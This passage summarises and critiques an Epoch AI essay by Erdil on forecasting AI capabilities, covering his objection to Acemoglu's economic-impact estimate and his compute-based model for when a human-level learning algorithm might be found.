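Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and assume that AI won't do what no benchmark yet records. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent and badly for tasks it can't do at all. His evidence includes Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities, which had no entry for answering questions, writing programs, generating images or doing mathematics. By 2025, these were among AI's best-known uses.

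Erdil applies this to a well-known forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of those tasks by about 15% raises output by roughly 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better versions of current language models, but he objects to holding the 20% share fixed for a decade. If that share rose to 60% and nothing else changed, the same calculation would give 2.4%.

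Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate from a benchmark on which every model scores zero. For such tasks, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which shows that a learning system can do them with a certain amount of computing and data. He thinks AI developers can already match the brain on both for most tasks and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. To estimate when they will find one, he assumes that the search requires somewhere between the computing developers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every tenfold increase within that range as equally likely to be enough. If the total computing used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15 tenfold steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says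 the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10³⁶ operations would certainly be enough, the same method gives 50% before any adjustment. Erdil also picked his examples of failed extrapolation after the fact, and his alternative has been tested on few resolved forecasts. Even so, the Erdős results illustrate his main point, since four of the first five models scored zero weeks before OpenAI released solutions to many of the same problems.
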